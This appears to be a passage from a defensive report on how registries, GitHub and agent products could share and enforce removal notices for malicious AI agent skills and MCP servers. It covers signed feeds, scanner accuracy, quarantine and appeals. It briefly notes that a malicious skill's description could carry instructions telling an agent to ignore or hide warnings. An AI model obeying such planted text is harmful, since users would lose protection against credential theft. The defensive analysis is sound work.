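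Moore and Clayton's *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (2008) looked for the reason in six months of phishing-site lists from several sources. Two of the lists came from takedown companies that didn't share them with each other. With both lists, the researchers could tell when one company knew about a site that a bank was paying the other to remove.

Clayton reported in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* that sites stayed up about five days longer when the hired company never learned of them, and about two days longer when it learned of them after someone else. Moore said in Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* that more than a third of the pages impersonating banks were unknown to the hired company.

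The researchers also estimated that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk. That figure is less reliable than the figures for delays because it comes from what Clayton calls a "rough and ready" model. The delays may not be entirely due to the lack of sharing, since a site that one company overlooked may have been harder for everyone to find, but a company still can't remove a site it doesn't know about.

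Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* proposed that takedown companies give competitors their raw, unverified lists of suspected phishing sites. Each company would then pick out the sites that imitated its own clients. Eric Olson of Cyveillance, a takedown company, objected in a comment on the post. He argued that detection takes a lot of investment, and that the best companies would leave the market if they had to give the results to weaker rivals.

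This objection is weaker for skill registries, which don't make their money from lists of malware. It could apply to the security companies that find most malicious skills, but they already publish many of their findings, probably partly as advertising. However, they often leave out the details a registry needs. For example, Koi's list of 341 malicious skills mostly omitted the accounts behind them.

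Nobody seems to have repeated the phishing study for malware. The closest evidence is a case in which five malicious Edge extensions stayed available for many months after their Chrome versions were gone. Microsoft removed them within a day of hearing about them. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* gives some idea of how much one organisation can miss. Somewhat less than half of the new npm reports in a shared malware database came from outside GitHub, even though GitHub runs npm and scans its packages. The figure doesn't show how much sooner anyone removed a package because of those outside reports.

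### One campaign in five registries

A North Korean campaign called Contagious Interview shows how much work it takes to report malicious packages to each registry separately. The attackers published fake developer tools, such as logging libraries, on npm, PyPI, Packagist (for PHP) and crates.io (for Rust), and as Go modules. Boychenko's *North Korea's Contagious Interview Campaign Spreads Across 5 Ecosystems* lists 14 packages and modules. The researchers reported those that were still live to their registries and asked GitHub to remove the attackers' accounts.

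The crates.io team promptly removed its package and the account behind it, and the Go team blocked the modules. But some of the other packages were still available when the researchers published their findings.

A notice that listed only package names would have helped little in finding more of this malware, because the names differed between registries. The Python, Go, Rust and PHP packages mostly contacted the same server, so its address would have been a better search term. The npm packages used other servers, and the researchers connected them to the campaign through account names and links to repositories. Two of the npm packages contained no active malware yet, so npm's staff could justify removing them only if they knew who had published them.

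### The database that package registries share

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has run a public database of malicious packages since 2023, starting with more than 15,000 reports. Researchers can submit reports through GitHub, and OpenSSF's *How to contribute* requires a review of each one. Some security companies and scanners supply reports in bulk.

The reports use OSV, a format for describing vulnerable software that also works for malware. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) explains that each malware report has an identifier starting with "MAL-". A program can send a package's name and version to OSV's public service and get back any matching reports.

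Here is a shortened entry for an invented npm package, which contains the MCP server by the author of tidy-invoices:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "1.7.5",
  "id": "MAL-2026-99999",
  "published": "2026-12-07T15:00:00Z",
  "modified": "2026-12-07T15:00:00Z",
  "summary": "Malicious code in tidy-invoices-mcp (npm)",
  "affected": [{
    "package": {
      "ecosystem": "npm",
      "name": "tidy-invoices-mcp"
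    },
    "versions": ["1.0.3", "1.0.4"]
  }],
  "database_specific": {
    "malicious-packages-origins": [
      { "source": "example-researcher" }
    ]
  }
}
```

*Open Source Vulnerability format* (Chang and Cox, 2026) defines most of these fields. If two copies of an entry differ, the one with the later `modified` time is authoritative. The `ecosystem` field distinguishes packages with the same name on npm and PyPI. In this example only two versions are malicious, so an installer could still accept version 1.0.2. An entry can also cover a range of versions, or every version.

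If the report turns out to be wrong, the database's maintainers add a `withdrawn` field with the time it was withdrawn. Other registries have to check for this field, because a registry that only adds new entries would keep blocking a harmless package after everyone else had cleared it.

Without the origin, GitHub would keep importing its own reports, because it both contributes to the OpenSSF database and imports from it. Skill registries would also need the origin to tell whether two notices are independent. If one registry removes a skill because another did, and then publishes its own notice, a third registry's staff might take the two notices as independent confirmation when both depend on a single scan.

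Reports in a common format can still be incomplete or wrong. GitHub found that descriptions are frequently empty and that some entries name no usable version. Its importer rejects an entry if required fields are missing or in the wrong format. Small errors also matter when software compares versions exactly. One of Douglas's sample queries looks up version 1.4.1 of axios, a popular npm package, although the compromised version was 1.14.1.

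### What an entry for a skill or MCP server would need

The OpenSSF database already accepts MCP servers that people install from npm or PyPI, as the report on postmark-mcp shows. However, OpenSSF limits the database to packages from ecosystems that OSV supports, and OSV's list from January 2026 includes VS Code extensions but not skills or remote MCP servers. *skills registry threat models* (2026) adds that no skill registry has its own package URL type, so scanners have no standard identifier for matching an installed skill.

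OSV can already describe a range of commits in a git repository, so an entry could list the repository that contains tidy-invoices and the commit that added the password-stealing line. But the entry would cover the whole repository, including any harmless skills in it, and wouldn't match a copy in another project.

A notice for an agent component would need more information:

| What to record | For a skill | For a remote MCP server |
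|---|---|---|
| Location | Source host, account, repository and folder | The full web address |
| Version | The commit that added the malware, and the last safe commit if there is one | The dates when the server is known to have been malicious |
| Files | Content hashes of the whole folder and of the harmful file | Nothing, because outsiders can't see the server's code |
| Connections | Addresses it downloads from or sends data to | Other addresses it directs the agent to |
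| Reason | A fixed category, such as confirmed malware, suspected malware or withdrawn by the author | The same |
| Scope | One version, the whole skill or everything from the account | One address or everything from the operator |
| Origin | Who found the problem, and which registry acted on it | The same |
| Possible losses | The kinds of passwords and files it could take | The kinds of data that agents sent it |

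A fixed category for the reason would avoid the ambiguity of "deleted" in the official MCP Registry.

A removal notice should state its scope because some skill registries combine removing a version, removing a skill and banning an account in one operation. *skills registry threat models* points out that an attacker who publishes one malicious skill with an honest developer's stolen token can get all of that developer's work hidden. Other registries that copied the decision without a stated scope would repeat the mistake.

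A shared removal notice could extend the existing OSV format. OSV already identifies Swift packages by their git repository address, and an entry for a VS Code extension can specify Open VSX instead of Microsoft's store. OSV's maintainers could combine these ideas in a new ecosystem for skills, identifying each skill by its repository address and folder. Registries could put the hashes and other details in the format's `database_specific` field until they agreed on standard names.

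Copies with identical files could share one notice, which would need to list each repository location separately. For an edited copy, registries could publish another notice and link the two with OSV's `related` field. Chang and Cox specify that this relationship isn't transitive, which should avoid the oversized groups that SkillReuse produced.

While the malware is still online, a public notice could contain only its hashes, to avoid showing people where to download it. The addresses could go privately to registries and source hosts. An agent product could check a user's copy against the hashes without needing the addresses.

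### Polling, push messages and signed feeds

With polling, a registry's software regularly checks for new notices. GitHub imports reports this way, looking for files in the OpenSSF database that have changed since its last check. Polling is simple, and the publisher doesn't need to know who is reading. If a registry's server is down for an hour, it can collect everything it missed when it comes back. The disadvantage is that the registry doesn't receive a new notice until its next check.

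With push messages, the publisher contacts each registry as soon as there is something new. This can be fast, as with npm's mirrors, which copy most new packages within a few seconds. But the publisher needs an up-to-date list of recipients, which the maintainers of the official MCP Registry may not have. A registry can also miss a message while its server is down, without its operators ever finding out. The safest arrangement is to send push messages to registries that sign up for them and have all registries poll as well.

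A signed feed is a list of notices with a digital signature that software can check using the publisher's public key. The signature shows who issued the list and that nobody has changed it, so a user can download it from a mirror without trusting the mirror's operator. Recipients can poll for the feed, or the publisher can push it to them.

At least one signed feed for skills is already in use. Prompt Security's *ClawSec Suite* is an add-on for OpenClaw that compares a user's installed skills with the company's list of warnings. It can check when the agent starts or the user begins a new session, with checks at least five minutes apart, and users can add a scheduled scan every six hours. By default, it rejects a list without a valid signature, but a sample script in its instructions doesn't verify the signature, so anyone who copied it would lose that protection.

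ClawSec's public key comes with the add-on. This is normal, but an attacker could publish a copy with a different key and then send its users false warnings or none at all. Prompt Security sensibly advises people to verify the key through a separate channel before first use.

### How attackers could interfere with a feed

Suppose a publisher issues list 40 in the morning and list 41 at noon, and only list 41 includes the skill tidy-invoices. The skill's author has taken over a mirror that distributes these lists and wants to hide the removal.

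| Attack | Protection | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Forging a list that omits tidy-invoices | Signature | The attacker doesn't have the publisher's private key, so the software rejects the list |
| Replaying list 40 to someone who already has list 41 | Sequence number | The software rejects any list with a lower number than the latest one it has accepted |
| Withholding list 41 from someone who has list 40 | Expiry date | List 40 expires after, say, six hours, and the software then knows that it is missing something |
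| Quietly changing an old notice, or giving some users a different list | Public log | Anyone can compare the list they received with a permanent record of what the publisher issued |

A signature alone wouldn't stop a replay, because list 40 is genuine. The Update Framework, a widely used design for protecting software updates, calls this a rollback attack. It uses the term "freeze attack" for withholding newer lists, which keeps the user's software at an old state without anyone noticing. Freezing is the simpler way to hide a removal, because the attacker only has to block a download.

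An expiry date forces the publisher to sign a fresh list every few hours even if nothing has changed, which means keeping a signing key on a server connected to the internet. The Update Framework limits the damage if that key is stolen by using it only to sign short-lived statements about which list is current. Other keys, which can stay offline, sign the contents. A thief who took only the online key could delay news of a removal but couldn't forge one.

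Keeping the other keys offline would slow urgent notices, though, because a person would have to sign each one. For malware, a publisher might reasonably keep a key online that can add notices but can't change the rules about who may sign them. If someone stole that key, the publisher could replace it and withdraw any false notices the thief had signed.

Prompt Security's instructions for ClawSec don't mention sequence numbers or expiry dates. The add-on remembers which warnings it has seen, but it uses this record to identify new warnings. An attacker who could interfere with the download might therefore be able to supply an old signed list that leaves out a recent warning.

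A public log makes changes to a notice visible, though it can't stop a publisher from making them. The log works only if somebody regularly compares it with what users receive. Go uses such a log for the hashes of its modules, so developers can detect changes to a published version. *skills registry threat models* found that skills rarely have anything similar. MCP has no such log, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems. It also has no built-in way to check whether a server has changed since it was approved.

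The log's timestamps can also settle disputes about dates. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes using them to decide when a service's signing key stopped being valid, because someone who steals a key can put any date on a message but can't change when the log received it. The proposal covers keys rather than components, but the same method would let a registry prove when it issued a notice, and therefore whether a directory kept offering a skill after the warning was public.

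None of these protections can make a notice true. A researcher can make a mistake, and an attacker can submit a false report that the publisher then signs. GitHub publishes imported malware reports without human review because, in its words, "a review queue measured in days is a gift to the attacker". It has three safeguards against bad data:

- Each import has a maximum number of new reports. If there are more, the import stops, publishes nothing and alerts the staff.
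- Every report can be traced to the exact change in the OpenSSF database that it came from.
- Staff can undo a whole import at once.

The limit could cause delays. In a campaign like ClawHavoc, many accurate reports arriving at once might stop the import when people needed it most. Skill registries could reduce this risk by counting reports about popular components separately, since incorrect reports about them do the most damage.

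### How much harm a slow directory does

A simple calculation shows which directories matter most. Suppose that three directories offer copies of tidy-invoices when another registry issues a removal notice. (All the numbers here are invented.)

| Directory | Installations per hour | How often it checks for notices | Average delay | Expected extra installations in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Hourly | 30 minutes | 25 |
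| B | 20 | Daily | 12 hours | 240 |
| C | 5 | Never | The whole week | 840 |

If a directory has $r$ installations per hour and checks every $d$ hours, a notice is equally likely to arrive at any point between two checks. It waits half the interval on average, so the expected number of extra installations is

$$E = r \times \frac{d}{2}.$$

For directory B, this is 20 × 12 = 240. A directory that never checks keeps adding installations for all $T$ hours, so $E = rT$. A week has 168 hours, so the total for directory C is 5 × 168 = 840.

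Directory C has 7% of the installations per hour but causes 76% of the extra ones. If its operators checked once a day, its expected number of extra installations would fall from 840 to 60. That would prevent 780 installations, whereas instant push messages to both A and B would prevent 265. Persuading the operators of small directories to check at all would therefore prevent more installations here than making large directories faster.

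The result depends on the length of the period, because Directory C overtakes B only after two days. In a very short attack, the busy directories would matter more. The calculation also assumes that installations continue at a steady rate, that each directory removes the skill as soon as it reads the notice, and that people who can't get the skill from one directory don't go to another. It applies only if the files are still available, so it doesn't cover a directory that merely links to a repository GitHub has deleted.

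In practice, somebody may want to review the notice before acting on it. If that takes $h$ hours, the formula becomes

$$E = r \times \left(\frac{d}{2} + h\right).$$

A ten-hour review at directory A would raise its total from 25 to 525, more than twice B's total. A quarantine during the review would prevent most of this increase.

Delays also add up when directories copy from one another. If B got its notices from another directory that also checked only once a day, the average delay would be 24 hours and the expected number of extra installations would be 480.

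### What agent products already do about installed copies

Even a directory that acts instantly can't remove skills people have already installed. The agent product has to remove them, and each product installs components in its own way. *Agent Plugins* describes a draft common format for packaging skills and MCP servers, which many products have adopted, but it leaves distribution and installation to each product.

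Claude Code has part of what is needed. SchemaStore (2026), a public collection of definitions for settings files, includes a setting called `forceRemoveDeletedPlugins`. If a marketplace's owner turns it on, Claude Code automatically uninstalls any plugin the owner removes from the marketplace and flags the removal to users. The table of optional fields in Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* doesn't include this setting, so some owners may not know about it. The table does include `renames`, where owners can record that a plugin has a new name or no longer exists.

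Neither setting has a field for a reason, so users can't tell whether the plugin was malware or its author retired it. Both also depend on the owner of that one marketplace, so if a different marketplace has removed the same plugin as malware, nothing happens to the installed copy.

Claude Code also lets a company's administrators block whole marketplaces. It checks the block when somebody adds a marketplace and when a plugin is installed or updated, but this doesn't appear to disable plugins that are already installed. However, every time Claude Code loads a marketplace, it checks for misuse of Anthropic's reserved marketplace names and refuses to load the marketplace if it finds any. Anthropic could presumably have it check a list of malicious plugins at the same point.

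GitHub lets companies restrict its Copilot products to MCP servers in the company's own registry. In principle, an administrator could block a malicious server for employees by deleting it from that registry. But GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* warns that the feature compares only names or IDs, and that users can get around it by editing a configuration file. A malicious server could pass by using an approved server's ID. An approved server that turned malicious in a new version, as postmark-mcp did, could also pass because its name would stay the same.

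The feature is still a public preview. GitHub instead recommends that an administrator list the permitted servers in settings that users can't override. This method is harder to evade because it can compare web addresses, but it can't detect changes to the program behind an approved address.

GitHub's alert service, Dependabot, now warns developers about malicious packages from eight ecosystems if they turn the alerts on. It checks a project's dependencies, so it would probably miss an MCP server that appears only in an agent's settings. It also has no reports about skills to check against.

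ClawSec, an add-on for OpenClaw, covers both installation and start-up. If a user tries to install a skill on its list, ClawSec stops and asks for a second confirmation. It also asks before removing an installed skill. This protects people from a mistaken warning, but a skill that steals passwords could keep running until the user answers.

### What a better check would do

To enforce removal notices, a product would have to compute the hashes of downloaded files before each installation and look them up in the latest list. It would have to do the same at start-up for every skill on the machine, because a skill may have been added to the list since the last check. For agents that run continuously, it should repeat the check every few hours.

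The start-up check has to run before the agent reads anything from the skills, because a malicious description could contain instructions to ignore warnings or hide them from the user. Ordinary code, not the model, should therefore do the comparison and show the user the warning.

Matching by hash would also require better records than most products keep. *skills registry threat models* notes that the files where installers record a user's skills typically contain names and versions but no hashes. If a product recorded the hash of the original download, it could identify where an edited copy came from and ask the user to review it.

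When the feed is unreachable, an agent product can reasonably keep using the last valid list and show a warning once that list has expired. Refusing to start would be a mistake, because a network failure would then disable everyone's agents, and an attacker could do the same by blocking the feed. New installations can wait until the feed is reachable, since a user who is offline can rarely download a skill anyway.

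ClawSec already falls back to a local copy of its list. Claude Code can do something similar with marketplaces. If it can't update its copy of a marketplace in the background, it normally deletes that copy and downloads a new one, but users can set it to keep the old copy so that their plugins continue to work. The old copy won't include any removals made since the last successful update.

For confirmed malware, a product should stop the skill first and then ask the user whether to delete it. It could move the skill's folder to a place the agent doesn't load skills from. This ends the immediate danger, keeps the evidence and lets the user restore the skill if the notice was wrong. For a remote MCP server, the product would refuse to connect to the server's address.

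### Stolen passwords and tokens

If a product removes a malicious skill without telling the user, the user has no reason to replace any passwords the skill stole, and the attacker can keep using them. The user needs to see a warning even if the skill is already gone.

A notice should list the kinds of credentials a component could have taken. For tidy-invoices, the notice might list cloud passwords, the date the malicious line first appeared, and the address that received the stolen data. Users who installed the skill before that date and never updated it would know they were probably safe.

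The user should disconnect the agent or stop the skill before replacing the credentials, and should replace them from a different machine, because malware that is still running could steal the new ones. Changing a password may not cancel access tokens that a service has already issued, so those need revoking separately. The user should then check the accounts for anything the attacker added, such as a new token, an unfamiliar login or changes to a repository.

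Services could do some of this automatically. GitHub and npm can revoke tokens they issued if they know which ones the attackers took, as PyPI did after Shai-Hulud. But stolen credentials shouldn't go into a public notice, even in part. A researcher who finds them on an attacker's server should send them privately to the services that issued them.

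## Who should decide on a removal, and how are mistakes corrected?

A shared removal notice can spread a mistake as quickly as a correct warning. If one registry's staff wrongly label a skill malicious and twenty other registries automatically copy the label, an honest author's skill disappears from all of them at once. How far a notice should spread without further checks depends on how reliable the original decision was.

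### Three scanners on ClawHub

Scanners are the cheapest way to decide on removals, but they rarely agree with one another. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of scanner on 67,453 ClawHub skills.

| Scanner | What it looks for | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Known malware in a skill's files, and web addresses with a bad reputation | 5,225 (7.7%) |
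| Static analysis | Risky patterns in text and code, such as exposed passwords | 4,434 (6.6%) |
| SkillSpector | Risky instructions and excessive permissions | 32,856 (48.7%) |

Together, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the total. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. Only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total, were flagged by all three.

Koc and colleagues measured the overlap between two scanners, $A$ and $B$, by dividing the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged:

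$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The highest overlap was 10.4%, between static analysis and SkillSpector. This figure overstates their disagreement because SkillSpector flagged far more skills. Even if it had flagged every skill that static analysis flagged, the overlap would have been only 13.5%. It flagged 79% of them, but that isn't strong confirmation because it flagged almost half of all skills. VirusTotal and static analysis flagged similar numbers of skills, and their overlap was 6.5%.

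Much of the disagreement comes from the scanners looking for different things. SkillSpector gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files. The warning was reasonable, since the skill uses the user's login, but the skill wasn't malicious.

ClawScan, which makes ClawHub's final judgement, also considers information such as where a skill came from. It labelled 206 of the skills malicious. If ClawHub had instead deleted everything that any scanner flagged, it would have removed 35,444 skills that ClawScan didn't consider malicious and missed 50 of the 206. Deleting only the skills that all three scanners flagged would have caught at most 14 of the 206, because SkillSpector had no result for the other 192, and would still have removed at least 454 skills that ClawScan didn't consider malicious.

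ClawScan's labels aren't a perfect standard either, because a language model produces them and the published dataset includes no human verdicts. ClawScan labelled one skill suspicious even though a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it. The skill controls Roku television devices and could also take commands through Telegram, which its author hadn't properly disclosed. A human reviewer would probably ask the author to fix the description.

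In June 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *The sorry state of skill distribution* that marketplace scanners also miss malicious skills.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate scanner gives mostly false alarms when malware is rare. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about one in 627. Here is what would happen if a scanner caught 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest:

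| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 149 | 982 | 1,131 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 97,241 | 97,249 |
| Total | 157 | 98,223 | 98,380 |

Only 13% of the flagged skills would be malicious. In general, if a share $p$ of all skills is malicious, and the scanner flags a share $s$ of the malicious skills and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the probability that a flagged skill is malicious is

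$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}.$$

When $p$ is this small, the result depends mostly on $f$. For nine in ten alarms to be correct, the scanner must wrongly flag no more than about one in 5,900 harmless skills.

Real scanners fall well short of that. In an older test of malware detection for Python packages, Chainguard's *Taming bad Python packages* reports alarms for nearly 15% of 986 random packages and nearly 60% of malicious ones. A newer tool did much better in its developers' own test. Garnet Guard's *A second reviewer for every dependency update* reports that it flagged all 52 malicious releases and 606 of 18,181 ordinary updates. At the same false-alarm rate, it would still flag about 3,300 of the 98,223 harmless skills. Its developers sensibly describe a flag as a reason to review an update rather than proof that the update is malicious.

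A second scanner can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two independent scanners with the error rates in the table would both flag about 142 malicious skills and only ten harmless ones. ClawHub's scanners can't easily confirm each other's flags in this way, because a skill with a trojan in its files may have ordinary instructions. Two registries that use the same scanner can't do so either, since they will probably make the same mistakes.

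### Quarantine before deletion

Of the 1,131 flagged skills, 982 were harmless. If a registry deleted everything flagged, these would lose their listings, perhaps permanently. Quarantine would temporarily stop people from installing them, and reviewers could then restore them.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on two costs. Let $H$ be the average harm prevented by blocking a malicious skill during the review, and $C$ the average harm caused by blocking a harmless one for the same time. Quarantining everything is better than leaving it available if

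$$149H > 982C,$$

which means that $H$ must be more than about 6.6 times $C$. For a quarantine of a day or two, that seems likely. A stolen cloud password can cost somebody far more than a short wait for a skill. Permanent deletion makes $C$ much larger and prevents little extra harm, because the quarantine has already stopped new installations.

However, $C$ grows each day a harmless skill waits for review. If each review took 20 minutes, one person would need more than nine weeks to review 1,131 skills. Reviewers are scarce even at established registries. PyPI received more than 2,800 malware reports between the 2025 and 2026 PyCon US conferences. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook describes a team of one full-time safety engineer, a few volunteer administrators and outside researchers.

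Reviewers should therefore start with the most popular skills, where a mistake in either direction affects the most people. Other registries can copy a quarantine immediately, as long as they record it as a quarantine and wait for the review before deleting anything. Agent products should be more cautious about disabling installed copies, because that can interrupt users' work. They could block new installations during a quarantine and disable existing copies once a reviewer confirms the malware.

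### Who may report, and how much a report counts

Reports from people can be much more reliable than scanner flags. PyPI's administrators quarantined roughly 140 projects in late 2024 and later cleared only one of them. But if anyone can trigger a quarantine, competitors and attackers can misuse it.

PyPI accepts reports from every logged-in user but gives more weight to those from selected security researchers, called Observers, who can report through a separate API. In 2024, PyPI was considering automatically quarantining any project reported by two Observers, or by one Observer and one ordinary user. Someone with a hundred fake accounts therefore couldn't get a project quarantined without an Observer's report. Under the rule ClawHub introduced in February, reports from four ordinary users were enough to hide a skill.

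PyPI hadn't settled on the exact rule at the time, and its report on the Telnyx attack doesn't give the number of trusted reporters who triggered that quarantine. The almost two-hour wait after the first report suggests that PyPI needs more trusted reporters, or reporters in more time zones.

The European Union has a related system under its Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services. A national authority can name an organisation as a *trusted flagger* if it has relevant expertise, is independent of online platforms and reports carefully. Platforms must handle a trusted flagger's reports of illegal content first, but they still decide what to do about them. PyPI's trusted reporters have more power, because their reports can block a project before an administrator reviews it.

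Skill registries could share a list of trusted reporters, so that a researcher with a good record on ClawHub wouldn't have to start again on skills.sh. The registries would need to track reporters' mistakes and remove careless reporters from the list. They should also count two reports based on the same research as one. Otherwise, a security company's blog post could trigger removals everywhere because several trusted reporters had repeated its claims.

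### What GitHub's staff can decide

GitHub holds the original files of many skills, so its staff can stop installations that a registry can't. But GitHub (2021) says it restricts as little content as possible because software projects often depend on one another.

When GitHub restricts malware samples posted for research, it usually requires visitors to log in, and it removes the samples only as a last resort. A login requirement would still let researchers get the files, but it would probably break many skill installations, since installers can normally download public repositories without an account.

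Malicious copies inside honest projects are harder to deal with. According to its *DMCA Takedown Policy*, which covers copyright complaints, GitHub can't disable individual files in a repository. If a complaint concerns only part of a repository, GitHub gives the owner about one business day to remove that part before disabling the whole repository. The same procedure would suit a project whose developer had unknowingly copied tidy-invoices, the invented password-stealing skill. GitHub's malware policy doesn't promise such a warning, although it says GitHub will contact the owners of restricted research projects where possible.

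The malware policy also has no rule about forks. In copyright cases, GitHub leaves forks online unless a complaint includes them, because they have different owners, who may have changed the files or have a right to use them. If a project has more than a hundred forks, GitHub may disable all of them at once, but only if the person complaining first states under oath that they have reviewed a representative number and believe that all or most of the forks infringe their copyright.

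Techdirt's *GitHub Promises To Alert Users To DMCA Notices Before Taking Content Down* welcomed this approach because it protects forks that don't infringe copyright. The argument is weaker for malware, because a fork with a working password stealer is dangerous even if its owner has the right to copy the file. But some forks may belong to researchers, and others may date from before the attack. GitHub could search each fork's current files for the harmful file's hash and disable any fork that has a match, apart from clearly labelled research collections. That would be fairer than disabling every fork, and much faster than waiting for someone to report each of the 413 TrojanPony forks.

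GitHub's malware policy sets no deadline for responding to reports. Documented response times range from under 12 hours for the fake Paperclip skills to six days for the fake book-to-skill project and about six weeks for the two repositories that Orchid reported. Some of the 10,000 similar repositories that Orchid later found had been online for more than a year. The fastest response followed a security company's report and the slowest followed a developer's support request, but three cases are too few to show that this affected the speed.

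### Three ways to divide the decision

One central authority could decide for everyone. Alternatively, registries could share advisories but make their own decisions, or users and companies could choose whose lists of malicious components to follow.

| | Central authority | Shared advisories | Users' own lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast if everyone follows its decisions automatically | Depends on each registry | Fast for people whose list includes the component |
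| Effect of a mistake | The component disappears everywhere | Some registries may notice the mistake | Only people who follow that list lose the component |
| Risk of abuse | Governments and competitors need to influence only one organisation | They need to influence several registries | They can influence a popular list, but users can switch |
| Registries that refuse to cooperate | Can ignore the authority | Can ignore the advisories | Can't stop users from blocking a component |

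A central authority would be convenient for honest authors and users, because everyone would know the rules and where to appeal. PyPI has a similar role for Python packages, but it stores the packages and can remove them itself. An authority for skills would have to persuade GitHub, dozens of registries and the makers of agent products to follow its decisions.

It would also attract pressure. A government could demand the removal of a skill that helps people avoid censorship, and a company could accuse a competitor's product of stealing data. Copyright complaints show that this concern is realistic. Techdirt describes how the American film industry's trade association got GitHub to take down repositories of Popcorn Time, a video-streaming program, although they contained none of the association's copyrighted material. An authority could limit the danger by handling only malware and publishing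 its evidence, but it might still give in to a government order.

With shared advisories, each registry makes its own decision, so one registry's mistake doesn't have to spread to the others. Package registries already work roughly like this through the OpenSSF database. Registries can also apply different rules to borderline cases. When OpenClaw deleted money-radar, the financial adviser that earned hidden commissions, another registry could have kept it with a warning. However, ten registries may have to review the same skill while people continue to install it. If they save time by copying the largest registry's decisions, that registry becomes a central authority in practice, without having agreed to hear appeals for the others.

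Companies have good reasons to choose their own lists. A bank can accept fewer risks than a hobbyist, and its security staff can check each skill before employees use it. Trail of Bits recommends that organisations set up their own collections of approved skills instead of relying on public marketplaces. Most individuals, however, will use whatever list comes with their agent, so Anthropic, OpenAI or Cursor would effectively decide for them.

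User lists are the best protection against a registry that refuses to remove malware, because the agent can check a skill's hash against these lists before installation, wherever the skill came from. Other registries can also stop copying from that registry, and GitHub can remove the original files.

### The case for an open registry

The maintainers of the official MCP Registry prefer to remove little and leave stricter moderation to the directories that copy its listings. There is a good case for this, because a tool for breaking into computers is useful to a security tester but unacceptable in a school, and one rule can't suit both. If a directory rejects a server unfairly, its developer can still reach users through another. A registry that removes little also needs fewer staff, which matters because there were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers in December 2025, according to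 Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*.

ClawScan labelled one skill malicious for promoting ways to get past CAPTCHAs and other bot checks on websites. Opinions on this decision could reasonably differ, because the skill may do what its user wants even though website owners would object. One directory could refuse to list it while another allowed it for authorised testing.

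The argument is much weaker for a skill that secretly steals its user's passwords. Hardly anybody would knowingly choose a directory that offered it, and the attacker gains more time with every directory that has to decide for itself. An open registry should therefore still remove confirmed malware and send notices, but leave disputed cases to the directories.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation seems a natural candidate for a central authority. It is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded it, and Anthropic gave it the Model Context Protocol. In its founding announcement, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) promised a neutral place for companies to develop agent technology openly. On 22 October, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it was also taking on Agent Skills, the standard format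 for skills.

The foundation doesn't appear to have taken on any role in removing malicious skills. Maintaining a format gives it no control over the files people publish in that format. The closest thing it has to a removal team is the maintainers of the MCP project's official MCP Registry, but skills have no official registry.

It could still help without judging individual skills, for example by maintaining a common format for removal notices and a shared list of trusted reporters. Its supporters include Google, Microsoft and Amazon as well as its founders. Many of them compete with one another, which should make it harder for one company to misuse the list. Smaller developers would have more reason to worry, since the large companies might agree on rules that suit only themselves.

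### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act applies to services offered in the EU, even if the company behind them is elsewhere. Its requirements depend on the size of the service:

| Type of service | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any hosting service, however small | Accept reports of illegal content, handle them promptly and carefully, and normally tell publishers why it restricted their content |
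| Public platforms, except businesses with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in yearly turnover or total assets | Also offer a free appeal for at least six months, take part in out-of-court dispute settlement, put trusted flaggers' reports first and suspend people who often send clearly unfounded reports |
| Platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Also assess the risks their service creates for society, take steps to reduce them and pay for independent audits every year |

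ClawHub probably counts as a hosting service because it stores skills that authors upload. An aggregator that crawls GitHub may not count as one for those listings, since the authors never asked it to store anything. It's also unclear whether the law covers a free registry run by volunteers. The size limits apply to the whole business, so skills.sh wouldn't qualify as small just because only a few Vercel employees work on it.

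Hosting services are generally not liable for illegal content they don't know about, but they can lose this protection if they learn of it and fail to act quickly. A notice giving the exact address of a skill reported as malicious could therefore push a slow registry to act, but it could also lead a registry worried about liability to delete the skill without checking it.

The Digital Services Act doesn't require a registry to tell other registries about a removal or to disable installed copies. If every registry complied fully with the Act, an honest author would be better protected against an unfair decision, but copies of tidy-invoices could remain on any registry that nobody had notified.

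### Notice, reasons and appeals

An author can't correct a mistake without knowing about it. GitHub's *2022 Transparency Report* (2023) says the company tells users about restrictions and the reasons for them whenever possible.

If an attacker has taken over an author's account, a malware notice sent there may reach only the attacker. The registry should also try another contact, such as the address on the project's website. After the attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx, PyPI staff worked with the real maintainers to remove the malicious releases and replace the stolen tokens.

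The notice should identify the affected version and the harmful file, and describe what the file does. An honest author needs this information to respond, and an attacker already knows it. The registry can keep its detection methods secret.

GitHub distinguishes between an appeal, in which the user says the decision was wrong, and a request for reinstatement, in which the user agrees to fix the problem. Both would be useful for skills. The author of a harmless skill could appeal, while a developer with a hijacked account could remove the malware and ask for reinstatement.

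GitHub accepts appeals for six months, and humans make all the decisions. If the person handling an appeal also made the original decision and wants to reject the appeal, a different employee has to review it independently. This is a good rule, but small registries may not have a second reviewer, so they could ask another registry's staff to review the case.

An author shouldn't have to appeal separately to every registry that copied a decision. The registry that issued the original notice should hear the appeal, and the others should follow the result unless they have evidence of their own.

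### Two false removals

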